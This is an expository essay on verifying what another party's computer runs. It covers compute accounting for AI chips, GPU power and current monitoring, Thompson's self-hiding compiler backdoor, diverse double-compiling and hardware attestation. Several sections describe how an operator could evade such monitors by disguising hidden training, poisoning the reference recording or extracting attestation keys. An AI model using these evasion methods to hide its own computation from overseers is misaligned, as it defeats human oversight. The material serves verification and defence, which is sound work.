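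An older technique for correcting faulty programs shows the principle. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100,000, keeping only the last five digits, and somebody has altered it to answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57. The user picks a random number *u*, asks for 68 + *u* and 57 − *u*, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. If *u* = 31,407, the answers are 31,475 and 68,650, and their sum is 100,125, which the program returns as 125. The user gets the right result without asking the program for 68 + 57.

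This also works if errors are common but scattered at random. In Goldwasser and colleagues' version, the program is wrong on 15% of inputs. All three answers are then right about 61% of the time, and the majority answer from a few hundred attempts is almost certainly correct. A saboteur could still defeat this simple version by corrupting every sum that begins with 68. For their machine-learning results, the researchers therefore design the queries so that each one, on its own, looks like a random draw from the population of inputs. A saboteur can't corrupt the answers to many such queries without making the model visibly inaccurate.

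The guarantee requires no trust in the model but does require knowledge of the task. The true answers must lie close to a function with suitable structure, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. "Half the cost" is linear, so the second charity could reconstruct the amount from answers about other amounts, although dividing by two would be easier. It can't reconstruct the first charity's decision whether to pay at all from decisions about other wells unless it knows how those decisions are related. The second charity must also control how the program runs, because a discloser that runs its own program can refuse to have its answers corrected.

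### Code written to be checked

An honest discloser can make its code easier to check before submitting it. With Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated circuit, it could hand over the original key, which makes the circuit easy to check. The first charity could also write its payment program as a decision tree with, say, 40 possible outcomes. The second charity could then read every path and would find the one that refuses payment after the first of March.

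For a program too complex for that, the discloser can supply a proof that it behaves as promised, a technique called proof-carrying code. The two charities agree on a precise statement of the promise. The first charity then proves that its program satisfies the statement, and the second runs a small proof checker on the program and the proof. A false proof fails the check, so the second charity doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. The discloser does most of the work, and it should know why its own program behaves as promised.

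The verifier still has to choose the right statement to prove. "The program pays half if the other half arrived before the first of March" has a valid proof, but the second charity would still lose its money. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code among the methods that gain assurance by giving up something else, such as generality. A discloser can limit that loss by writing a simple routine for this one agreement and leaving the rest of its code unchanged. The proof then also has to show that the rest of the code can't override the routine.

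A missing proof is stronger evidence of dishonesty when more honest charities could supply one. Suppose the second charity thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is honest, and that a dishonest charity can never produce a valid proof. If 90% of honest charities could supply one, its absence lowers the probability of honesty to 13%, below the one third that would justify cooperating. If only 30% could, the probability is still 51%, and the second charity should pay. The second charity can make a missing proof more informative by proposing a simple programming language before anybody writes the code, so that an honest charity would have little trouble proving what its program does.

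## A computer operator who may hold undeclared capacity

Suppose the second charity has a valid proof that the March program pays its half. The program runs on the first charity's server, which the first charity says is just large enough for the job. If the server is larger, the first charity has a reserve of undeclared computing capacity. It can use the reserve to run a second program, which the proof doesn't cover.

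The first charity could also use a reserve to defeat the verifier's tests, by simulating an honest program or by running the checking procedure in advance. How large a reserve must be to be dangerous depends on the hidden routine. A script that cancels payments needs almost no computing, while secretly training a large AI model takes thousands of chips for months.

### What a puzzle can prove

Suppose the second charity sends a puzzle that nobody can solve within a minute using fewer than 30 units of capacity. If the right answer comes back in time, the first charity had at least 30 units available. If no answer comes back, the second charity learns nothing about the upper limit, because the first charity may not have tried. A machine with 1,000 units can behave like one with 20, but not the reverse. Disclosure games have the same asymmetry, because a player can show a document it holds but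 can't show that it holds no others.

A common puzzle asks for an input whose hash falls below a target. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that looks random, so the solver has to keep trying inputs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the solver needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the chance that *n* attempts are enough is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

A machine that can make 1/*p* attempts in the time allowed therefore succeeds 63% of the time, and one a tenth as fast succeeds about 10% of the time by luck. One puzzle is weak evidence of a machine's speed, but the total number of attempts needed for 100 puzzles usually falls within about 10% of its average.

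The result is still only a lower limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that puzzles made of useful calculations have the same limitation.

### Keeping the machine busy

A contributor to a 2023 forum discussion suggested a way to turn this lower limit into an upper one. The contributor thought that detailed logs might convince a verifier that certain code was running, but not that nothing else was. To rule out other code, the verifier has to know the discloser's total capacity. If the capacity is 100 and the declared work takes 70, the verifier can demand hash puzzles that take up the other 30. The puzzles fill spare computing capacity in the same way that random data fills memory in an erasure proof.

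Let *A* be the machine's real capacity, *B* what the declared work really costs and *Q* what the puzzles really cost. The capacity left for a hidden routine is

$$A-B-Q.$$

The verifier estimates that the machine has a capacity of 100 units, of which the declared work uses 70 and the puzzles use 30, leaving none free. If the declared work uses only 50, then 20 units are free, although every result and every puzzle answer still arrives on time. If the machine's capacity is actually 120, another 20 are free. If the discloser knows a method that solves the puzzles with 20 units, that frees another 10. With all three errors, 50 units are free, which is half of the verifier's estimate of the machine's total capacity.

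Another participant described how a discloser could cause such errors. It could deliberately run slowly while the verifier measured it, for example by storing data inefficiently or ignoring some of its own results. It could also have a faster algorithm, or use its hardware in a way the verifier hadn't thought of. The first contributor agreed that this would complicate matters and suggested requiring standard hardware. That would rule out some tricks, but the verifier would have to check that the hardware was standard, and the discloser could still run a better algorithm on it.

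Memory is easier to fill than computing capacity because nobody can reliably compress random data. Most useful programs, unlike Gligor and Woo's polynomial, come without a proof that no more efficient method exists.

An agent with no capacity left also can't examine an unexpected message or defend itself against an attack. The contributor who proposed the puzzles accepted this and could imagine only two uses for them. Agents might fill their capacity briefly during an important negotiation, or a much stronger party might impose the puzzles on a weaker one, as a feudal lord might keep his vassals too busy to plot and protect them in return. Two equals could take turns, but each would be exposed while the other was free.

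### Accounting for AI chips

The problem has a practical version. Governments might agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and each would then want to know that the other's data centres were doing only the work they declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an approach called compute accounting:

1. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do. For a training run, this includes the data, the settings, the random seed and copies of the model saved along the way.
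2. An inspector re-runs a few segments in a separate data centre that both sides trust, and checks that the results match the register.
3. The inspector adds up the chip time that such checks have confirmed and compares it with the total that the chips could have delivered.
4. The operator argues that the remaining time is too short for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the inspector accounts for 95% of their time over 90 days. The missing 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running for the whole period. Whether that is enough for a violation depends on the agreement and on how efficient training has become by then.

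Re-running shows that the declared work took place, but it may have taken less computation than the accounts allow for. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, this recalculation raises a training run from 10²⁵ operations to 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that falsely claimed to have recalculated the results could use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations for something else. This is the same problem as when the work declared as 70 units needed only 50.

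An inspector could avoid this problem by restricting communication between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with other chips. This would leave enough communication for a model that answers questions in text, but a large training run has to move a lot of data between groups, so the groups couldn't easily combine for one, however efficiently the chips work. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible with existing technology. They warn, however, that new training methods might need less communication, and that strict limits could obstruct permitted work with images or video.

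They estimated that operators could start keeping registers within a year but that re-running would take one to five years to develop. Rival governments would have to trust the same data centre with some of their most closely guarded code.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter can set an upper limit on the number of operations, which puzzles can't. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how tight that limit is for an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020. They assume the meter is accurate and that somebody has already confirmed that the declared work took place.

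The energy cost of an operation varies. On their chip, the declared work, which used 16-bit numbers, cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the data. Hidden work with 8-bit numbers could cost as little as 0.51. If the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the chip's published 16-bit capacity, the most hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a multiple of the same capacity, is

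$$\beta(h)=\min\left[\frac{(2.19-1.10)\,h+0.13}{0.51},\ 2(1-h)\right].$$

The first expression is the energy limit. The verifier has to allow for an energy use of 2.19 per declared operation. If the real figure is 1.10, the difference is enough for about two hidden operations for each declared one. The 0.13 covers uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second expression is the time limit. Hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

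The limit is loosest at *h* = 0.42, where it is 1.16. The meter then can't exclude more hidden operations than the whole chip could do in 16-bit numbers. This is a pessimistic figure, because it assumes that everything favours the operator at once. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without drawing more energy than an honest run. Further information lowers the limit:

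| What the verifier knows, each row adding to the one above | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of one chip |
|---|---|
| Energy used, and the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| What the declared work costs in energy, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the realistic AI calculations the researchers tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power was never at its lowest | 0.059 |

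The last two rows depend on assumptions about the operator that the verifier can't check with the meter. The figure of 0.34 also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for establishing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running leaves the limit at about 1.

The formula supports filling the chip with declared work, since the time limit falls to zero at *h* = 1. But real programs rarely reach a chip's published maximum. The researchers' 16-bit code reached 247 trillion operations per second, against a published 312 trillion. A chip that ran this code all the time would have *h* = 0.79, and the formula would still allow hidden work of 0.42. The verifier can't dismiss this allowance as an artefact of the published figure unless it knows that nobody could do the declared work faster.

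Even the lowest figure in the table leaves about 18 trillion operations per second. Losing 94% of every chip's capacity severely restricts an operator who wants to train a large model, but a script that cancels payments would run easily in what remains.

### Timed challenges

Puzzles can also show that a chip is running other work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of puzzle on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the more powerful H100. Some required hashing, some required a long chain of calculations in a fixed order, and some required multiplying large matrices, which is most of what AI models do. The puzzles took longer to solve when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

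The verifier accepts the chip if it answers fast enough on average. This again tests for a minimum. A chip that is faster than the verifier expects, or uses a better method, could answer in time while also doing other work.

In another of their tests, the verifier places a random 60-gigabyte block in the H100's own memory. At unpredictable moments, it sends fresh random numbers and asks for a value that depends on them and the block. If the operator has moved the block to the computer's main memory, the data has to travel back to the chip, and the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. A language model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit beside the block, so it pushed part of the block out and caused a clear delay. A model small enough to fit in the remaining space would not have caused that delay.

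The continuous puzzles used considerable extra power and slowed permitted work. The memory test had little effect on power use or speed, but the block took up memory that a permitted model might need. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work, and they don't claim to prove what a chip is running. The tests also can't distinguish one H100 from another, so an undeclared H100 could respond in place of the declared one.

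### Comparing a chip's current with a recording

An inspector can instead learn what measurements to expect from the declared work. Scher and Thiergart suggested giving the inspector temporary access to the operator's code. While permitted work ran, the inspector would record measurements such as the chip's power use. Later, without seeing the code, the inspector would check that new measurements stayed close to the recorded ones.

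Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one Nvidia H200. He clamped a sensor around the chip's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts and generating text, plus idle periods. A program learned the pattern of this work alone, with no examples of hidden training, and flagged any five-second stretch that looked different.

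The program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. For continuous monitoring, he set it to raise an alarm when it flagged three of five successive, overlapping stretches. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically three seconds after the training started, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

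That false-alarm rate could still be too high for a data centre. If 10,000 chips each raised alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate is also uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. It raised no false alarms while generating text, but it did so for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

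#### A faulty recording

The check's reliability depends on the recording it uses. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would notice at once. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal. It then misses hidden training, without an alarm to reveal the fault.

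The inspector therefore has to establish the identity claim earlier, by confirming that the chip is running the declared work before recording what that work looks like. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days, and then test the monitor with work that they know to be training. In his experiment, a sound monitor flagged all of this training, and one with a faulty reference flagged 0.17% of it. A monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden work that looks more like the declared work than the known training does.

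He used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and his disguises weren't designed to defeat this monitor. The results are encouraging for a first test, but a data centre that serves many models to many users would have far more kinds of declared work to record.

#### Learning to recognise training

The more common method is to train a program to recognize forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp trained one on 930 labelled recordings of an H200's current, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). The program distinguished model training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on.

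They then disguised training in four ways and tested whether a program that had learned from three of the disguises could detect the one left out, repeating this for each disguise. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule aimed at a distinctive phase of training raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so one that fools the program may still not be worthwhile for the operator.

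Gargiulo and Kulp's program estimates whether a chip is training a model. When Kimpson applied one version of it to his own recordings, it classified every stretch of declared prompt reading as training. Kimpson's monitor checks only whether the work resembles what the operator declared, so an undeclared weather simulation would presumably set it off too. An alarm is therefore poor evidence of forbidden training, but it is a good reason to ask the operator what the chip was doing, since undeclared work of any kind matters to the completeness claim.

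### Chips that nobody has declared

All these measurements concern chips that the inspector can find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared computing as two problems. The inspector has to account for the use of known data centres and establish that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. An inspector might limit the hidden work on every known chip to 6% of its capacity, but those readings would not detect a warehouse of unknown chips.

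The proposals for finding hidden chips rely on people as well as technology. Employees might report a violation, interviews might expose inconsistent accounts, and intelligence agencies might intercept messages about it. Satellite images could also help. It is unclear how well this would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The proposals cover only the use of thousands of chips for months, which would be hard to arrange without a large staff. But the first charity could keep a second computer in a cupboard, and perhaps only one person would know.

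An operator can choose where to cheat. If inspectors would detect hidden work on known chips 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, a determined operator would build the data centre, and the stronger check on known chips would make little difference. The operator could also split the hidden work between places so that the unexplained part in each looks harmless.

Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so their factories are easier to watch than the many small, hard-to-find sites where operators could scatter the chips. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and use cameras to check that none left. If the factories had made 10,000 chips and the inspectors could locate 9,700, at most 300 could be working in secret. The inspectors would get an upper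 limit on hidden capacity without the operator having to prove anything about itself, provided that the production records were complete and no other factory was making such chips.

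## A compiler that hides its own addition, and the regress of checking the checker

A proof about the March program covers its source code, the text that people write and read. A processor can't run that text until a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, and the translation may contain a hidden routine that the source code lacks. The second charity could also read the compiler's source code and find nothing wrong, but that wouldn't be enough, because another compiler had to translate that code.

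In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a compiler can pass on behaviour that appears in no source code. He began with a harmless example. A C compiler written in C has to translate "\v", the symbol for the vertical tab character, into the number 11. The first time, a programmer has to write 11 into the compiler's source code. Once the old compiler has translated that version, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v", because the new compiler already translates "\v" correctly. The number is then gone from the source code, but every compiler built from it still contains it.

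Thompson used the same trick as a quine to hide a routine in a compiler. When the altered compiler translated the program that checks passwords, it made that program accept a second password that he knew. When it translated a compiler, it inserted the code for both additions. After building the altered compiler once, he could delete both additions from the source code. Anyone who then used it to translate the clean source code got another altered compiler.

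The first charity's compiler could add the payment-cancelling script in this way. The March program's source code would then be consistent with the promise, but its machine code would not be.

### Each checker needs a checker

The second charity could ignore the source code and inspect the machine code with a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions. But somebody had to compile the disassembler as well. Schneier writes in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that Thompson tried his compiler on a real victim, and it altered the disassembler to hide the addition. The security researcher David A. Wheeler reports in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a bug made Thompson's compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The victims noticed the growth, contrary to Schneier's claim that they never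 noticed anything, and experimented until the compiler stopped copying its additions. Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what had been going on.

Thompson remarks that he could instead have altered an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels. To trust the March program, the second charity has to trust the compiler, the disassembler that examined the compiler, the operating system that ran the disassembler, and the processor. Thompson's moral is, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Few people could follow that advice, since they would have to make a processor too. Gadi Evron (2009), in a mailing-list discussion of Wheeler's work, concludes, more practically, that the chain continues until people take something on faith.

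### Compiling twice with a second compiler

Wheeler found a way to test a compiler without trusting it. He built on a short message Henry Spencer posted in 1998, published a first version of the method in 2005, and extended it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

Suppose the first charity uses compiler A and discloses both its machine code and its source code. It says that an earlier compiler, P, produced A's machine code, and it discloses P's source code too. The second charity has an unrelated compiler, T. It then does the following:

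1. It compiles P's source code with T. Call the result stage 1.
2. It compiles A's source code with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
3. It compares stage 2 with A's machine code, bit by bit.

If *s* stands for source code and *c* for a compiler's machine code, the two compilations are

$$\text{stage1}=\mathrm{compile}(s_P,c_T),\qquad \text{stage2}=\mathrm{compile}(s_A,\text{stage1}).$$

One compilation wouldn't be enough, because two compilers normally produce different machine code from the same source. Stage 1 will therefore differ from P's original machine code. But both are translations of P's source code, so they should produce the same output when given A's source code as input.

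If A contains additions like Thompson's and T doesn't, then neither stage 1 nor stage 2 contains them, so the comparison fails. When a compiler compiles itself, as many do, A and P have the same source code, so the second charity has less to read.

#### What a match proves

Wheeler proved that, if his assumptions hold, a match means that A's machine code does what A's source code specifies and nothing else. He checked the proof with automated tools. A separate proof shows that an honest compiler does match under normal conditions. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but the cause may be innocent, such as a compiler that writes the current time into its output. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler with a malicious addition.

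The method compares bits because no algorithm can decide in general whether two different programs always behave alike, for much the same reason as in Rice's theorem. Comparing bits is easy, and Wheeler's second proof shows that compilers with no hidden additions can pass such a strict test.

A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless. If A's source code openly contains an instruction to cancel large transfers, stage 2 will contain it too, and the comparison will succeed. So the second charity still has to read the source code of both A and P. That is much easier than reading machine code, and after a match the charity knows it is reading the right text.

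#### What the test assumes

The second charity has to trust T only to translate P's source code correctly. T may be slow, full of bugs, or even contain malicious additions, as long as none of these affects this translation. P has to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. The machines that run the test and the program that compares the results must not falsify them.

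The machine code under test must also be the code that the first charity uses, which is the identity claim again. An altered operating system could show inspectors a clean copy of A but run a different one. Wheeler suggests switching the suspect machine off and reading the file directly from its storage.

These assumptions are easier to defend than blind trust in A, because the second charity can choose T after the first has altered A. To avoid detection, the first charity would have to make the same alteration to every compiler the second might choose. The second charity could even write a simple compiler itself and keep it secret.

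Suppose the verifying agent thinks there is a 20% chance that A is altered, and a 5% chance that T would hide the alteration. If an unaltered A always produces a match, then a match reduces the 20% to about 1.2%. If another compiler has an independent 5% chance of hiding the alteration, a second match using that compiler reduces it to about 0.06%.

Independence is hard to establish, though. Developers have applied Wheeler's method to GNU Mes, a small C compiler that other projects use as a starting point. They compiled it on three versions of Linux, with three major versions of GCC, and got identical results. Wheeler welcomes the test but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because all three runs relied on GCC and many of the same components. The developers later repeated the test with another compiler, tcc. In his dissertation, Wheeler compares a pass to a legal proof rather than a mathematical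 one, because usually nobody has proved that T is free of the same additions.

#### Below the compiler

Wheeler replies to Evron that the word "compiler" can cover more of the system. If source code for the operating system and libraries is available, the tester can include them in the comparison, which leaves an attacker fewer places to hide an addition.

Chips are much harder to include. Two untampered chips can differ in small defects, so an exact comparison would reject good ones. Contracts often prevent a chip's designers from seeing exactly what the factory builds. Wheeler also mentions a sabotaged processor that University of Michigan researchers demonstrated in 2016, using a kind of sabotage that a single factory employee could carry out. An X-ray method from 2019 might let inspectors compare a finished chip with its design without damaging the chip. But testing one chip doesn't show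 that another is safe, even if the factory made both at the same time.

### A program short enough to read

The second charity can also deal with Thompson's compiler by not inheriting a compiler. It can start with a program so short that a person can read its machine code, then build everything else from source code.

Guix, a Linux distribution, used to start from about 250 MB of ready-made programs. At one byte per second, a person would need almost eight years to read them. For common PC processors, it now starts from hex0, a 357-byte program that would take six minutes to read at the same rate. Hex0 converts hexadecimal digits into the corresponding bytes and ignores comments, so its own source code can list its machine code with an explanation of each instruction. Anyone with the processor's manual can check the explanations.

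Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a chain in which hex0 builds a slightly more convenient tool, which builds another, and so on up to M2-Planet, a compiler for a small part of C. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, and later steps build tcc, then old versions of GCC, then newer ones. At each step, a program built earlier translates the source code of the next.

In August 2026, Zakaria reported building a current C++ compiler, Clang 22.1.8, from the same 357 bytes (*A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel*). Two common libraries he compiled with it passed all 236 tests he ran. The documentation of another project, StageX, describes a chain that starts from 181 bytes (*bootstrapping journey*).

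These figures don't include everything the builder has to trust. Zakaria's system lists every program that ran during the build and that it hadn't built itself. The list contains the 357-byte seed and a ready-made shell, a program that runs commands. Guix's diagram of its chain shows a driver program of about 25 MB below the seed, more than 70,000 times its size. Both chains also need an operating system and a processor. Some developers avoid relying on an existing operating system by starting with a tiny program that boots on its own and builds a simple kernel, but that program still needs a processor.

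A short seed also leaves much more source code to check. Hex0 takes minutes to read, but modern compilers are far longer, and Zakaria says a language model helped him write the rest of his chain. A malicious line anywhere in this code could still reach the finished compiler. Starting from a readable seed ensures only that the line appears in the source code, where a person can find it.

### A key inside the chip

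With either method, the second charity can learn what a program contains, but not whether the first charity's server is running it. The software-only protocols needed precise timing or isolation to determine this. Hardware attestation instead uses a secret key inside the chip.

The chip signs a measurement, a fingerprint of the loaded code, together with the verifier's fresh random number. This would stop Stiennon's cheat, who showed one program and ran another, because he would need a signed measurement of a program his machine had not loaded.

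The signature is meaningful only if no other software can use the key. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a small device that authenticates its measurement with a key it shares with the verifier. The researchers modelled the protective hardware as a set of simple state machines and used a program to check every state the machines could reach. Their work exposed a flaw in an earlier design, which assumed that interrupts stop as soon as the processor is told to disable them. Malware could have used the short delay before interrupts stopped to get at the key.

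Their proofs also assume that the processor follows its specification and that nobody attacks it physically. They assume that the compiler preserves the meaning of the code it translates, because there was no verified compiler for such small processors at the time. The second charity could test the compiler with Wheeler's method, but it has to rely on the manufacturer for the processor and the key, so the regress ends there.

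Attackers have extracted such keys from commercial chips, and anybody who has a chip's key can sign a measurement of code that the chip isn't running. According to *Remote Attestation*, designers usually ignore attackers who can physically reach the device, because a protocol alone can't stop them. But the first charity has the server in its own building and can spend months trying to open the chip. The second charity would again do better to keep the device or leave it with somebody neither charity controls.

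### A rule about when to ignore the rule

Suppose all these checks succeed, but the program only recommends payments, and the first charity's trustees make them. Their written policy is to follow the program, but they have an unwritten rule to ignore that policy when their savings fall below £10,000. If they disclose that rule, the second charity can ask when they would make an exception to it, and then when they would make an exception to the exception.

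For a fixed program, this regress is finite, because every rule for overriding another rule or changing the code is in the code itself or in the data it uses. The second charity may fail to recognise an overriding rule when it reads one, but it doesn't have to look anywhere else. The trustees have no text that contains all their rules, and they can reconsider any rule, including their rules for reconsidering.

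Economists face the same regress when they explain imperfect decisions. They often say that thinking takes effort, so a sensible agent chooses the decision procedure that best balances that effort against the benefit. But choosing the best procedure is also difficult. The agent would need a procedure for choosing procedures, and then another for choosing that one. Lipman (1991) asked in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* whether a model could include all of these levels.

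In his example, an agent can take $100 or a second payment, which is zero if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it's prime. It could guess, use a calculator, or first read a book about algorithms to find out whether the calculator is worth using.

Lipman calls the available actions *D*₀. *D*₁ adds the procedures that compute something before choosing an action. The agent may be uncertain about these procedures too, for example about how much they cost, so *D*₂ adds ways to investigate them, and so on. He looks for a set of options *O* for which

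$$O = D(U(O)),$$

where *U*(*O*) is the agent's uncertainty about those options, and *D* gives all the options it has once it can investigate that uncertainty. If the equation holds, going up another level adds nothing. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point.

#### Past the infinite list

Adding a level for every whole number is generally not enough. A procedure could investigate a question from level 0, then one from level 1, and so on without limit. No numbered level contains this procedure, because each level contains only procedures that investigate the levels below it. But an agent could follow it once all the numbered levels are available.

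Lipman therefore adds a level after all the numbered ones, then another after that, and so on. He proves that this longer sequence reaches a fixed point, provided there is some limit, κ, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can examine in one computation. The limit can be infinite, but without any limit there would always be more possible computations than the agent's uncertainty could cover, because Cantor's diagonal argument shows that every set has more subsets than members.

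The level α is a fixed point if every procedure *d* available there satisfies

$$\mathrm{cf}(\alpha) > \max(\kappa,\ \#H_d).$$

Here #*H_d* is the number of sequences of results that *d* could produce, and cf(α), the cofinality of α, is the length of the shortest rising sequence of levels that reaches α. If the inequality holds, no procedure draws on enough levels to reach α from below, so every procedure must already have appeared at some lower level. Lipman also shows that the number of result sequences has an upper bound, and that some α has a cofinality above that bound.

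The agent doesn't have to think through all these levels. The economist uses them to build a model that leaves nothing out, and then assumes the agent chooses whatever seems best to it. The agent may still be badly mistaken about what is best.

#### Does the fixed point help a verifier?

The theorem shows that a complete model of the trustees' options exists, but using it requires knowing how the trustees see each option. Lipman takes this as given, whereas the second charity is trying to find it out. The theorem doesn't let the charity predict what the trustees will do, because trustees who will always pay have a fixed point, and so do trustees who will stop paying when money is short.

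The failure of the infinite list matters for the verifier because even trustees who disclosed their exceptions level by level forever could leave out a rule that depends on all the levels at once. The second charity should instead ask for the completeness claim, a single statement that covers every rule, such as "nothing else can stop this payment". The charity can check such a statement for a device whose whole memory it has filled, but it can't examine the trustees in the same way.

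Lipman's final assumption suggests looking at the trustees' incentives instead. If they choose what seems best to them, the second charity doesn't need to know all their rules, as long as paying seems best in every situation that could arise. A large deposit that they would forfeit by not paying would make this more likely. The second charity would still have to judge whether they might want to keep the money more than they want the deposit back.

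### Where the regresses end

Mutual prediction can continue forever unless a random stop or a proof about both programs ends it. The regress of checkers differs because a computer has a finite number of layers. The second charity can work down from the March program through the compiler and operating system to the processor, but there is no lower layer that can check the processor. People can examine the factory that made it, and others can examine those people. This could also go on forever, so at some point the second charity has to assume that somebody is honest and competent.

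In a fixed program, the regress of rules that override other rules ends once the verifier has read all of the code, but an agent that can always reconsider has no last level of rules to disclose. Lipman's model ends the regress by assuming that the agent does what seems best to it, and the verifier can't confirm that assumption by reading more rules.

The second charity can at least choose which assumption to rely on. The first charity would save half the cost by cheating. A chip manufacturer could help it cheat, but probably has little to gain from a dispute over a well.

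## Two agents that build a common successor

The charities could also stop examining each other and set up a third organisation. Suppose they register a well fund with its own bank account, whose only rule is to pay the driller if both halves of the cost arrive within a month and otherwise return whatever it has received. Once the first charity's money is in the fund's account, neither its nightly script nor its trustees can cancel the payment, so the second charity doesn't need to know about the script or the trustees' unwritten rules.

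The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, similarly suggested that two AI systems could create a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and give it everything they own. Companies can cooperate by trading or merging. Trade involves bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing some deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep its staff working for its goals instead of their own. Dai thought the two AI systems could avoid that problem too. They would have to check the new system only while building it, which seemed to him much easier than verifying what an existing system is running.

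In 2009 Dai named the necessary technology "secure joint construction". The two agents bargain until they agree on a program. They build a machine to run it, each watching the whole process, then transfer all their resources to the machine and shut down. Dai adapted this from Tim Freeman's proposal for how one agent could prove what code it runs. In Freeman's version, only that agent lets a new machine replace it, and the verifier helps monitor the building.

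### Why going first is safe

Another participant in the discussion asked for a version simple enough to program, and Dai described a game with three stages:

1. Each player gives a construction service a string of text. The service builds one machine for each distinct string and uses the string as the machine's program.
2. Each player may transfer its resources to the machine, which then makes all of that player's moves.
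3. The machines, and any players that kept their resources, play the base game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose both players submit the same program. It cooperates on behalf of both if both have transferred, and otherwise defects on behalf of the one that has. If both transfer, they get 3 each. If only one does, the machine defects for it, and the other player does best to defect too, so they get 1 each. If neither does, they play the ordinary game and again get 1 each. The second stage therefore has these payoffs:

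| | Other transfers | Other keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Keep resources** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Transferring resources is never worse than keeping them, and it is better if the other player transfers too. If a player submits a different string, the service builds two machines. The agreed program then never receives both players' resources, so it defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. So submitting the agreed program and transferring to it is an equilibrium in which each player gets 3.

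A player can safely transfer first, because if the other then refuses, the machine defects and the first player gets at least the 1 it would have got anyway. In other games, defecting might not be the right fallback. Dai's general solution is a machine that, if B fails to transfer, acts exactly as A would have acted, and if A fails to transfer, acts exactly as B would have. One drawback is that B, who has to check the machine, can then read how A would have behaved.

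The copy-matching program also gives each player 3. Participants in the discussion worked out that exchanging source code and building a joint machine support the same outcomes in general. Some of these outcomes need a shared coin toss, which is easier for a joint machine. Two separate programs must each contribute to a shared random number, and if one reveals its contribution first, the other can choose a number that favours itself. To prevent this, they would need a cryptographic method, such as committing to their numbers before revealing either.

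### Watching instead of inspecting

The verifier didn't see an existing agent's past, but both parties can watch everything that goes into a new machine, which starts empty. The diagonal argument depends on an address whose content the verifier doesn't know, so it doesn't apply if the verifier sees every address being filled. The parties also choose the program, so they can pick one short enough to prove things about. The original agents may be too complicated for anybody to predict, but that doesn't matter if the successor makes the moves instead.

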